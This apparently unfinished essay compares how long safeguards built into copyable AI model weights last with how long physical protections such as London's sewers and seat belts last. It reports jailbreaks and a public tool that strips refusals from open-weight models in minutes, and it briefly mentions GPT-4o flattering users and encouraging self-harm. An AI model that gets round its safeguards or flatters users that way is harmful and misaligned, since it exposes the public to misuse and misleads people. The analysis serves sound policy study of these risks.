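# Why copyable model weights undercut physical-capital lock-in of AI safeguards

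## Model weights, safety training and what lock-in means

AI safeguards are measures that make an artificial intelligence model less likely to cause harm or help someone else cause it. Many of them are in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost and can also alter it. Older protections, such as sewers, sea barriers and car safety equipment, are physical objects that protect people for decades, partly because removing them is expensive and has to be done one object at a time.

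Once a model's weights are public, safety gains made inside them mostly do not last the way gains made in concrete or steel can, which matters to anyone who compares risks by how durable safety gains are. Safety training can be removed cheaply from a downloaded model, and whoever removes it can share the altered copy with everyone else. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data holds up better, though not against every attack. Protections that depend on scarce hardware, or on the companies that run models, are more likely to last, but only while people maintain them.

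### Weights and training

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes training as repeated correction, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes a mistake in order to improve its performance. Nobody writes rules for how the finished model will answer a question. The same weights determine what the model knows and how it behaves, so a developer who publishes them is releasing both.

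Training begins with pre-training, in which developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators (specialised chips, such as graphics processing units, used to train and run AI models). Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of information but has not been specifically trained in how to use it.

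Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which changes an existing model's weights by training it further on a comparatively small amount of data. Developers may give the model examples of good answers, or ask people to rate its answers and reward it for the kind they prefer. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. In one common form, adversarial training, developers write jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and train the model to resist them.

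Fine-tuning can remove trained behaviours from a model as well as add them, and it can cost far less than pre-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 on fine-tuning its V3 model, using the outputs of a larger model as training material. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese social enterprise Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, cites evidence that even ordinary, widely used data sets can weaken a model's refusals during fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own paperwork may therefore weaken the model's safety training without meaning to, and perhaps without noticing.

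### Safeguards inside the weights and around the model

Safety training is one of two main safeguards inside the weights. The other is data filtering, in which developers leave hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A model with safety training alone may know how to do something dangerous but decline to explain it. Good filtering leaves a model with little dangerous knowledge, and Tse and colleagues argue that this makes filtering unusually durable, since nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never acquired. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from the experiments so far that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering and does not durably protect against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Developers can try to keep virology out of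 a model by filtering, but they still need safety training to make it refuse harmful requests.

A second group of safeguards operates around the model while it runs. In June 2026, for example, the American developer Anthropic launched the same underlying model with two different sets of these safeguards, as Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's outputs for signs of misuse. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to extract the model's abilities to train a competitor, a less capable model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity classifiers, so Anthropic relies on checking who the customer is.

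Anthropic also monitors both models, keeping all traffic for 30 days because some attacks are spread over many requests and cannot be detected from any single one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes clear that Fable 5 has safety training too, but that training cannot account for what Mythos customers can do and Fable customers cannot, since the difference lies outside the underlying model. The company kept the same division in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

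Such outer defences can be strong while their operator controls them. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. However, the UK AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic does not expect any model to be completely immune to such jailbreaks.

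Downloading a model's weights leaves most of its operator's safeguards behind. Safety training and the effects of data filtering are copied because they are properties of the weights, but classifiers, monitoring and account checks stay on the operator's machines. Casper and colleagues think it worthwhile for developers to publish filters alongside the weights, but they add that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models for download in August 2025, it warned that some businesses would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections on its hosted services. Tse and colleagues call safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release. That is a little too strong, because the effects of data filtering, which they also discuss, persist too.

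### Open-weight and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model's weights stay with the developer, and users reach the model only through a service. Bengio and colleagues list several levels of closed access: models that no outsider can use, models that the public can reach only through an app, models that other software can call over the internet, and models that customers can fine-tune through the developer's service. This fine-tuning changes the weights and can override a model's refusals, but the altered copy stays on the developer's hardware, where the developer can monitor its use or shut it down.

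Most open-weight models are not open source, although people often call them that. Their developers publish neither the training data nor the training code, and some attach licences that restrict use. This has little bearing on how long a safeguard lasts, because someone who wants to alter a model's behaviour mainly needs the weights, and the legal restrictions in a licence do not stop the file from running.

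There are good reasons to release weights. Researchers can examine the model, communities can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and a hospital can run it on its own computers without sending patients' records elsewhere. If a model is too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may well justify releasing it. But open-weight models are no longer weak. Bengio and colleagues estimated early in 2026 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by less than a year. The gap is also small in some sensitive fields. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's own tests, in which its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risk.

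Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. Casper and colleagues show this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest public site for model weights. OpenAI acknowledged at the release that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, and that the company would be unable to add mitigations or revoke access.

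The developer of a closed model can withdraw or change it for every user, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The government had learned of a method for bypassing the model's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. It disputed the grounds for the order and found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. An open-weight developer could have published an improved version, but any user could have kept running the old one.

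Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse. But takedowns don't remove copies on private machines or copies already uploaded elsewhere. Tse and colleagues describe release as "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't undo the release.

A closed model stays closed only as long as its weights are not stolen or leaked. Thieves who took the weights of Fable 5 would get whatever safety training the weights contain, but none of the classifiers. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of such a theft, but Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

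### Physical capital, lock-in and upkeep

Physical capital here means long-lived built things, such as sewers, sea barriers, vehicles and computer chips. AI depends on physical capital too, because a model's weights are a file that does nothing until somebody runs it on hardware.

A measure is locked in against a person who can undo it if doing so would cost that person more than they would gain. It is fully locked in if this is true of everyone who can undo it.

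Under this definition, a measure can be locked in even if it is easy to remove, as long as nobody has much to gain from removing it. A driver could cut out a seat belt in a minute or two, but hardly any driver wants to. Lock-in also depends heavily on who is able to remove the measure. Only a few public bodies could dismantle a city's sewers, so what matters is what those bodies would gain or lose by doing it. For an open-weight model, lock-in has to hold against the most motivated person among everyone who has a copy of the file and the means to fine-tune it.

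Whether a measure is hard to undo (lock-in) is separate from whether it keeps working without upkeep. A sea barrier is very hard to remove, yet its gates will corrode and eventually stick if no one maintains them. AI measures can also have one of these properties without the other, sometimes in unexpected ways.

| Measure | Who is able to undo it | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Sea barrier | The public body that owns it | Regular maintenance of gates and machinery |
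| Safety training in an open-weight model | Anyone with a copy and the means to fine-tune it | The file does not wear out, but fixes reach only users who install them |
| Data filtering in an open-weight model | Anyone who can supply the missing material | The file does not wear out |
| Safety training in a closed model | The developer, and sometimes customers with fine-tuning access | New training as new jailbreaks appear |
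| Classifiers around a closed model | The company that runs the model | Staff, computing power and frequent retraining |

Unlike steel, model weights don't wear out, so a perfect copy of a model will have the same refusals in twenty years as it has today. But people will get better at bypassing them. Bengio and colleagues describe a "cat and mouse" game in which attackers keep finding new jailbreaks and developers keep training against them. The developer of a closed model can keep updating it in this way, but a downloaded copy keeps the weaknesses it had on release unless its holder replaces it.

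Closed models have a different weakness, which is that their developers can change the safeguards quickly. Anthropic tightened the safeguards around Fable 5 in under three weeks, and no physical obstacle would prevent a company from loosening them just as fast. If such safeguards are locked in at all, something other than the work involved must deter companies from undoing them. Bengio and colleagues mention reputation, law and commercial interest as the pressures that currently push leading developers towards safe deployment, and all of these can change without any change in the hardware.

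## Why physical protections tend to last

The owners of physical protections could abandon them too, but London still uses its sewers and the Dutch still close their storm barriers. Economists have studied this persistence mostly in things that many people would like to get rid of, such as awkward keyboards and coal-fired power stations, but the same forces also keep useful things in place. In *Carbon Lock-In*, a review of research on why fossil-fuel systems persist, Seto, Davis and colleagues (2016) describe lock-in as neutral, favouring whatever is already there, whether it does good or harm.

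### What holds a built thing in place

The builder of a sewer or a sea wall pays most of the cost at the start and can't recover it by closing the structure down. The money already spent is not in itself a reason to keep the structure, so the owner's later decision depends on the costs and benefits still to come. Puffert notes in *Path Dependence*, a survey of how past choices constrain economies, that obsolete machines may stay in use when running them costs less than replacing them. The case for keeping a protection is stronger still, because ending it saves only the upkeep. A breakwater needs money only for repairs, while a lifeguard service has to win nearly its whole budget again every year.

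Long service life also helps, but Puffert considers it the least interesting source of persistence because it ends when the equipment wears out. The British engineer George Stephenson took his railway gauge, the distance between the rails, from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railway routes still use his gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, although none of the original equipment remains in service. Railways almost never replace all their track and wheels at once, so each new part has to fit the old ones. A protection that other things depend on can last longer than its original materials in the same way.

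Economists call this path dependence, meaning that early events, some of them accidental, keep shaping an outcome long after their causes are gone. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the dominance of the QWERTY keyboard to three conditions. Typewriters had to match typists' skills, each additional QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and retraining typists was expensive. By the 1890s manufacturers could change a keyboard's layout at little cost, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

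The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute this example. According to Puffert, they showed that the evidence for a much better rival keyboard came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most. They also argue that people seldom stay stuck with something worse unless switching would cost more than it is worth. Their objection matters far more for whether markets fail than for whether protections last, because a protection that survives only because removing it isn't worth the cost has still survived.

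*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models such a process mathematically. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable to everyone as more people adopt it. In Puffert's numerical version, a buyer who prefers B initially gets a payoff of 10 from B and 8 from A, and every ten adoptions of a technology raise its payoff by 1. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, even buyers who naturally prefer B get a higher payoff from A, so all later buyers choose A.

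Chance decides which technology gets that lead, but small incentives can no longer reverse it. Arthur compares this to an island where everyone has settled on one side of the road, so paying a few drivers to use the other side would achieve nothing. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, reached the same conclusion about ordinary taxes and subsidies.

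Laws, professions and habits also grow up around a technology. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) describes how the car brought with it roads, service stations, university departments of highway engineering, a trade union, owners' clubs and a lobby that pressed the US government to build more roads. Each of these gave more people a reason to keep the system going. Unruh argues that technologies and institutions lock each other in, and that this lock-in is persistent but not permanent.

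How long an object can last is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to replace. Seto and colleagues report that it might take a carbon tax of up to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide for owners to replace coal-fired power stations, which can run for more than 50 years. Petrol and diesel cars have much shorter lives, but replacing them would take a tax of more than $1,000 per ton.

Many protections also work without anyone deciding each day to use them. A household's waste goes into the sewer whether or not anyone at home is thinking about disease. When a protection is spread over many separate objects, getting rid of it means paying to remove it from each one. Taking the seat belts out of a million cars costs roughly a million times as much as taking them out of one.

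### How durability adds up

Suppose a measure prevents an amount of harm *a* in its first year and loses a fraction *d* of its remaining effect each year after that, through wear, neglect or removal. It prevents *a*(1 − *d*) in the second year, *a*(1 − *d*)² in the third, and so on. These amounts sum to *a*/*d*.

A measure that prevents 100 deaths in its first year will prevent 5,000 in total if *d* is 2%, but only 200 if *d* is 50%. To match the durable measure, the short-lived one would have to prevent 2,500 deaths in its first year.

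| Annual loss (*d*) | Effect left after 10 years | Harm averted in the first 20 years | Harm averted in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 16.6*a* | 50*a* |
| 10% | 35% | 8.8*a* | 10*a* |
| 50% | 0.1% | 2*a* | 2*a* |

The formula is crude because it assumes that the danger never changes and that *d* stays constant. If the danger will disappear in 20 years anyway, the durable measure does about eight times as much good as the short-lived one, instead of 25 times. The formula also leaves out what would have happened otherwise. If London had been certain to get its sewers ten years later, the people who built them early could claim credit for only ten years of benefit.

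Lasting harms add up in the same way. Seto and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's existing power stations would emit 307 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if each ran for 40 years. The estimate is 98 billion tonnes for a 20-year life and 578 billion for a 60-year life.

### London's sewers

In the 1850s London had about 2.5 million people, and much of their waste ended up in the Thames. The stench in the summer of 1858 was so bad that there was talk of moving Parliament. Cholera was worse. Four epidemics between 1832 and 1866 killed more than 36,000 Londoners, according to *Sir Joseph Bazalgette and the Main Drainage of London* (Halliday, 1997). Bazalgette, chief engineer of the city's Metropolitan Board of Works, designed large sewers roughly parallel to the river that caught the waste before it reached the water and carried it east.

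Work on London's sewers began in January 1859 and continued into the 1870s. According to Halliday (2019), the project included 82 miles of intercepting sewers, 165 miles of rebuilt main sewers and 1,100 miles of new street sewers, and used 318 million bricks. Cost estimates vary, probably because they cover different works. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *London sewer system* gives £3 million, or about £342 million in today's money. *Sir Joseph Bazalgette and London's Sewers* gives £6.5 million by 1875 for some 1,300 miles of new and improved sewers.

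London's last cholera epidemic, in 1866, is a rough test of the sewers' effect, because much of the system was working by then but the low-level sewer that would serve the East End was not. Cholera killed about 18 people in every 10,000 across London, down from 62 in 1849, but 116 in the eastern parish of Stepney. This comparison overstates the sewers' effect, however, because the East London water company had let unfiltered water into its reservoirs. The areas it supplied, wholly or in part, had 93% of the deaths that a government inspector counted that summer. Clean water and good drainage are probably both reasons that London had no further cholera epidemics, even in 1892, when the disease killed thousands of people in Hamburg.

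Few of the people in charge understood why the sewers worked. Many doctors still blamed cholera on bad air, and John Simon, the government's chief medical officer, suggested after the 1866 outbreak that digging the sewers might have helped cause it by disturbing the soil. By 1870 he had accepted that contaminated water spread the disease. The sewers had carried the waste away in the meantime, which gave them a considerable advantage over measures that depend on the people in charge understanding the problem.

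Most of Bazalgette's London sewer system is still in use, according to the Science Museum Group's *Joseph William Bazalgette*. Good materials are part of the reason. Bazalgette's staff tested the Portland cement for the southern sewers 11,587 times and found that it grew stronger with age and under water. But some parts wore out or proved too small. The beam engines at the Crossness pumping station stopped work in 1953. Bazalgette had planned for 3.45 million people, about a quarter more than lived in London at the time, but the population had reached 4.2 million by his death in 1891. The authorities added more sewers and left the old ones in place.

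London's Victorian sewers locked in a flaw along with the protection. Bazalgette could not afford to build for the heaviest storms, so he included weirs that let diluted sewage spill into the Thames, on at most 12 days a year by his estimate. As the city grew and investment lagged, these spills became regular. To catch them, London built a 25-kilometre tunnel that cost £4.5 billion, according to *Thames Tideway* by PPF, one of the project's shareholders. Engineers made the last of its 21 connections to the Victorian sewers in February 2025, and by December the whole system had captured almost 13 million tonnes of storm sewage, according to Tideway's *2025* (2025). The Independent reported that the new tunnel has a design life of 120 years. Even at that price, the tunnel was an addition to Bazalgette's network, since replacing the network would have meant reconnecting a city that had grown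 up on top of it.

### Sea barriers and seat belts

The Dutch Delta Works also followed a disaster. On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke through dikes in the south-west of the Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Over the next four decades, the Dutch state closed off or narrowed most of the region's sea inlets with dams and movable barriers. The largest, the Eastern Scheldt barrier, opened in 1986 and cost around €2.5 billion. Engineers had planned a solid dam there, but fishermen and environmentalists objected. Before the concrete was poured, the government switched to a barrier with 62 gates that stay open in normal weather, a change that would have been harder to make later.

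Since then operators have closed the Eastern Scheldt gates against storms more than two dozen times. No flood on the scale of 1953 has struck the country, but this is weak evidence, because such storms come perhaps once in several centuries and only a few decades have passed. The Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam, finished in 1997, relies even less on daily decisions, because a computer closes it when dangerously high water is forecast. A main road now crosses the Eastern Scheldt barrier, and a large population lives and farms behind the region's defences. Removing the defences would mean compensating or moving those people, and would gain little beyond the maintenance budget.

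Car restraints are a harder test of whether physical protections last, because they are small, cheap and privately owned. The US government has required seat belts in new cars since 1968 and front airbags in all new cars since the 1998 model year. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that its safety standards together added about $839 to the price of an average 2001 car, in 2002 dollars. It also estimated that belts saved nearly 15,000 lives in 2017.

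A car lasts perhaps 15 or 20 years, but the protection of seat belts lasts longer because the law requires a belt in the next car too. Regulation preserves seat belts much as connecting track preserved Stephenson's railway gauge. Owners rarely tamper with their belts, since the belts protect them and cost almost nothing to keep.

Yet for years seat belts prevented much less harm than they could have, because they only work if people wear them. In the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven did. Use rose after states began to require it, starting with New York in 1984, and is now around nine in ten. Airbags don't have this problem because they inflate automatically.

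Regulators once tried to take away the choice of whether to wear a seat belt, too. Most cars of the 1974 model year had an interlock that kept them from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, many disconnected it, and before the end of 1974 Congress banned the government from requiring it. The interlock lasted only about a year, even though it was as physical as the belt itself.

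### Levees that nobody removed

New Orleans lost its flood protection even though nobody tried to remove it. When Hurricane Katrina arrived on 29 August 2005, levees and floodwalls failed in about 50 places and water covered some 80% of the city. The storm killed well over a thousand people, most of them in Louisiana. The US Army Corps of Engineers had begun the system after a hurricane in 1965 and had not finished it 40 years later.

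Neglect only partly explains the breaches. Several of the worst came from design errors. Floodwalls on two drainage canals gave way before the water reached their tops because engineers had misjudged the soil beneath them. The ground under New Orleans also sinks, and some defences stood about two feet lower than their designers intended. A levee on sinking ground protects less each year even if its owners do nothing wrong. In the formula, their maintenance determines *d*.

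The Corps rebuilt the system at a cost of more than $14 billion. In 2019, within a year of finishing the main works, it warned that sinking ground and rising seas could leave the new levees below their intended standard as early as 2023 unless it raised them. A city in this position will probably never remove its levees, but it can still lose their protection if it doesn't pay to raise them.

### Owners who want the protection gone

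Diesel pickup trucks are a more direct challenge to the idea that physical protections last. Modern ones clean their exhaust with filters, catalysts and other equipment coordinated by the engine's software. Although US law forbids it, some owners have all of this equipment replaced with a hollow pipe and load new software, known as a delete tune, that keeps the warning light off.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) that 557,478 larger pickups had lost their emissions controls in this way between 2009 and 2019, about 15% of those originally certified with such controls. The EPA worked from companies' sales records and assumed that each delete tune sold meant one altered truck. It could confirm 352,109 cases directly. For the rest it had only distributors' records, which it scaled up by assuming they covered a quarter, a half or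 three quarters of a product's sales.

The EPA was careful not to call this a national estimate. It had no sales data for 12 of the 57 product lines it knew of, and it left out trucks whose owners had changed the software but kept the hardware. A speaker on a podcast hosted by EPA (2023) said that nobody really knows the true rate and that it could be as high as 40% of all diesel trucks.

Owners have reasons to remove emissions controls that they don't have for removing seat belts. The controls take time and money to maintain, removing them can increase power and fuel economy, and the harm falls mostly on other people. In tests, trucks without controls emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that damages the lungs. The EPA calculated that the altered trucks would harm air quality as much as adding more than 9 million trucks with working controls, well over twice the number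 of such trucks on the road. Losing 15% of a protection can therefore increase the remaining harm by much more than 15%.

Even so, removal was slow. If owners had altered a constant share of the remaining trucks each year, 15% over 11 years would mean losing about 1.5% a year, and 40% would mean about 4.5%. In fact, about half of the tampering happened by the time a truck was three years old, which suggests that keen owners act early and the loss then slows. At these rates, most of the protection would remain after a decade, even though many owners wanted to remove it and could do so easily.

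Removal of emissions controls stayed fairly slow because somebody had to take the hardware out of each truck, and the owner had to buy a tune. The tune was only software, so sellers could in principle have given it to everyone, but they had a business to protect. As far as the EPA knew, they restricted each copy to one vehicle at a time, typically by asking for its identification number. Regulators could also target the trade, which was much easier than policing half a million drivers would have been. The EPA had identified 32 manufacturers of delete tunes, and in the few years before the report it resolved more than 70 cases involving over a million illegal devices of various kinds.

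Seat belts and emissions controls are both fitted to vehicles, required by law and removable in an ordinary garage, but only truck owners who remove emissions controls stand to gain much. This suggests that whether a protection lasts depends more on what people gain by removing it than on what it is made of. Sunk cost and long service life also matter less than they appear to. New Orleans had spent heavily on flood defenses meant to last for decades, and it flooded anyway.

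When people want a protection gone, the effort of repeating the removal limits the damage. Otherwise, the main danger is neglect, and the best defence is a large group of people who depend on the protection and can make someone pay for its upkeep. Physical objects often have both advantages, but a safeguard inside an open-weight AI model lacks the first, because the altered model can be copied and nobody has to repeat the removal.

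## How copying changes the cost of removing a safeguard

One person can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and share the modified copy with everybody, while each truck owner has to pay for a separate removal.

### Paying for every unit or paying once

Suppose *N* people each own an object with a built-in protection, and removing it costs *r* per object. An owner will remove the protection only if removal is worth more than *r* to them. If *n* owners do so, they spend *nr* in total and the other *N* − *n* objects stay protected. Raising *r* steadily increases the number of protected objects, because each increase deters whichever of the *n* owners value removal least.

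Suppose someone with a copy of an open-weight model removes its safety training, at a cost of *R* in money, time and skill, and then shares the stripped model. For everyone else who wants it, the cost is only *c*, which covers finding a copy, downloading it and getting it to run. If *n* people use the stripped model, the average cost per user is about *R*/*n* + *c*, which approaches *c* as *n* grows.

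Suppose 1% of a million holders, or 10,000 people, want the safeguard gone. If it is physical and costs $200 to remove from each object, they would have to spend $2 million in total. Some will decide not to bother, so at least 99% of the objects stay protected. If the safeguard is in a model's weights, one remover can serve all 10,000. With *R* at $200 and *c* at $1, they spend $10,200 in total, or $1.02 each. The $200 removal cost is realistic, since *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a model with 70 billion weights for less than that in computing time.

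| Cost of one removal | 10,000 separate removals | One removal and 10,000 copies | Cost per user with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $2 million | $10,200 | $1.02 |
| $10,000 | $100 million | $20,000 | $2 |
| $1 million | $10 billion | $1.01 million | $101 |

Making removal 5,000 times as expensive raises the cost per user only about a hundredfold. Hardly anyone would pay $1 million to alter a truck, but a single government or criminal group that paid that much to alter a model could share copies with everyone. But an organisation with that much to spend might well keep the altered model to itself.

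In both cases 990,000 holders still have the safeguard, so the share of people protected is a poor measure of what copying changes. With copying, all 10,000 who want to remove the safeguard can do so, including those who would never have paid $200 or who lack the skill. The low price may also attract people who had not cared enough to want it removed. If the 1% who want it gone would have caused 80% of the harm it prevents, the safeguard loses 80% of its value even though 99% of holders keep it.

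The number of holders also affects how likely it is that anyone removes the safeguard. Suppose each of *N* holders has a small, independent probability *p* of being willing and able to remove it and share the resulting model. The probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a million holders, this is about 10% if *p* is one in ten million, 63% if *p* is one in a million, and more than 99.99% if *p* is one in 100,000. To keep that probability below 1%, the developer would have to reduce *p* to about one in 100 million.

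These figures are only a rough guide, because real holders do not act independently. They read the same forums and learn from each other's attempts. But the figures show why making removal harder may achieve very little for a popular model until removal becomes extremely hard. With trucks, a safeguard that deters half of the people who want to remove it still prevents half of the removals.

### Non-rival goods

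Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it does not limit anyone else's. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) illustrates this by comparing a design with the ability to add. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, whereas a second copy of a design costs almost nothing. Removing the catalyst from a truck is like teaching someone to add, because the work has to be repeated for each truck. Removing a model's safeguards is more like producing a design, because the altered weights can then be copied at almost no cost.

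In *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, Romer (1990) expresses the same idea in terms of cost. The first unit of a non-rival good is expensive, and later units cost nothing. The cost of the first unit corresponds to *R* and the cost of each later unit to *c*, although *c* is never quite zero in practice.

A non-rival good can still be excludable, meaning that its owner can stop others from using it. Computer code is non-rival, but Romer notes that encryption or a law against copying can make it excludable. A closed model's weights are non-rival but excludable until the developer publishes them. Delete tunes for diesel trucks were also non-rival but excludable, because their sellers restricted copying.

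Free-riding does little to protect a model when *R* is $200. If anyone can copy a stripped model for nothing, each person who wants one has a reason to wait for somebody else to make it, and perhaps nobody will. Economists expect this to hold back the supply of goods that are both non-rival and non-excludable. But one person's curiosity, conviction or private use for the result can easily justify spending $200. Free-riding would be a more serious obstacle if removal cost millions.

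### The Financial Times and Alice investigation

The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times report, describes how the Financial Times used a publicly available tool to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The stripped model then responded on subjects that the original had refused to discuss. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, also published tests of models that people had already altered. Models in those tests responded to prompts involving biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

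The tool's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that these models had been downloaded 13 million times. If those figures are accurate, each altered model was downloaded about 3,700 times on average. If each removal took ten minutes, that is about a sixth of a second of work per download. A few popular models probably account for most of the downloads. One person can download many models, or the same model many times, so the 13 million figure does not show how many people use the models, let alone how many misuse them.

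Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports a separate count of more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face altered with the technique that the tool automates, up from about 600 in 2024. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, said that this work used to require a senior data scientist at a leading lab, but that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it.

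Copying also reduces the skill needed to remove a safeguard. The removal tool, like the weights, is a non-rival good, so anybody can now run what an expert wrote once. Copying therefore lowers *R* for each new model, as well as dividing it among more users.

The tool's creator claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google told the Financial Times that the technique was "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Assuming a constant annual loss is reasonable for diesel trucks, because their owners altered them over several years, but it fits a model poorly because the model may lose most of its protection against deliberate misuse on the first day.

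Much less is known about what people do with stripped models, because the models run on private machines that developers cannot monitor. Michigan Public found only scattered cases of harmful use, including one in which a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack. Stripped models also have legitimate uses, such as answering cybersecurity researchers' questions without refusing and helping police simulate possible terrorist attacks. The download figures are good evidence that copying makes stripped models widely available, but they do not measure the resulting harm.

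### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta tried to share the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, without making them public. It approved academic, government and industry researchers case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Soon afterwards a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the weights, which let people download them from one another without a central server. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta appeared to be sending takedown requests, but it defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

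Meta's approval process could work only if everyone with the file kept it private. If 500 people hold a file and each independently has a 99% chance of keeping it private, the chance that all of them do is less than 1%. One upload let anyone who could use a torrent get the file without Meta's approval.

That June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta about the leak. They warned that models like LLaMA would "always be available to bad actors" once released (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). They also complained that Meta had done little to limit LLaMA's answers. When asked for a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, LLaMA wrote one, while ChatGPT refused.

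Meta's main safeguard for LLaMA was its control over who could have the weights, and that control failed within days because people copied them. LLaMA had little safety training, so the case is not an example of anyone removing it.

### Why nobody can recall or patch released weights

A developer that has published a model's weights usually does not know who has them, and the people whose copies it would most like to alter are the least likely to cooperate. A carmaker replacing a faulty airbag, by contrast, can trace the affected cars by their identification numbers, and most owners are glad to have the repair done.

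Even a very quick withdrawal can fail to stop a model from spreading. In 2024 Microsoft researchers released the open-weight model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later, reportedly because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. A few hours is a fast response for any company, and many flaws take months to find.

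A patch changes only the copies whose holders choose to install it. A business that runs a customer service assistant on open weights has good reason to install a version with better safety training, though it may take a while. Someone who chose the old version for its weaknesses will keep it, so patches help much more with accidents than with deliberate misuse.

Models that others have built from the original add to the problem. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few open-weight models, the same flaw can cause failures in all of them. Correcting the original doesn't correct the models fine-tuned from it, each of which keeps the flaw until somebody rebuilds it. The original developer may not know that most of these models exist.

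### Why each new model needs its own safeguards

London's later sewers connected to the old ones, and US law requires a seat belt in each new car. Safety training has no comparable link from one model to the next. A developer that trains a new model from scratch has to repeat the safety training because the weights are new. A model fine-tuned from an older one inherits much of its behaviour, but the fine-tuning may weaken the refusals.

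Developers therefore decide with each release whether to include safeguards, and some decide against them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) notes that safeguards can make a product worse. It gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released some weights without safeguards and said it wanted users to test and refine moderation themselves. As more companies become able to build such models, their decisions will probably vary more. Governments could require safeguards, but developers in more permissive countries could still release models without them.

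If nine out of ten comparable open-weight models had safety training that nobody could remove, a person looking for help with something harmful would use the tenth. A breakthrough in tamper resistance would therefore protect against determined misuse only if every developer of sufficiently capable models adopted it. Removal tools carry over more easily from one generation of models to the next, as the creator's claim about Gemma 4 suggests, although a tool that works on one model will not necessarily work on another.

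Removing a model's safeguards adds little danger if an equally capable model without safeguards is already available. But the danger can still grow, because next year's least protected model may be more capable than anything available today.

### What the original copy still protects

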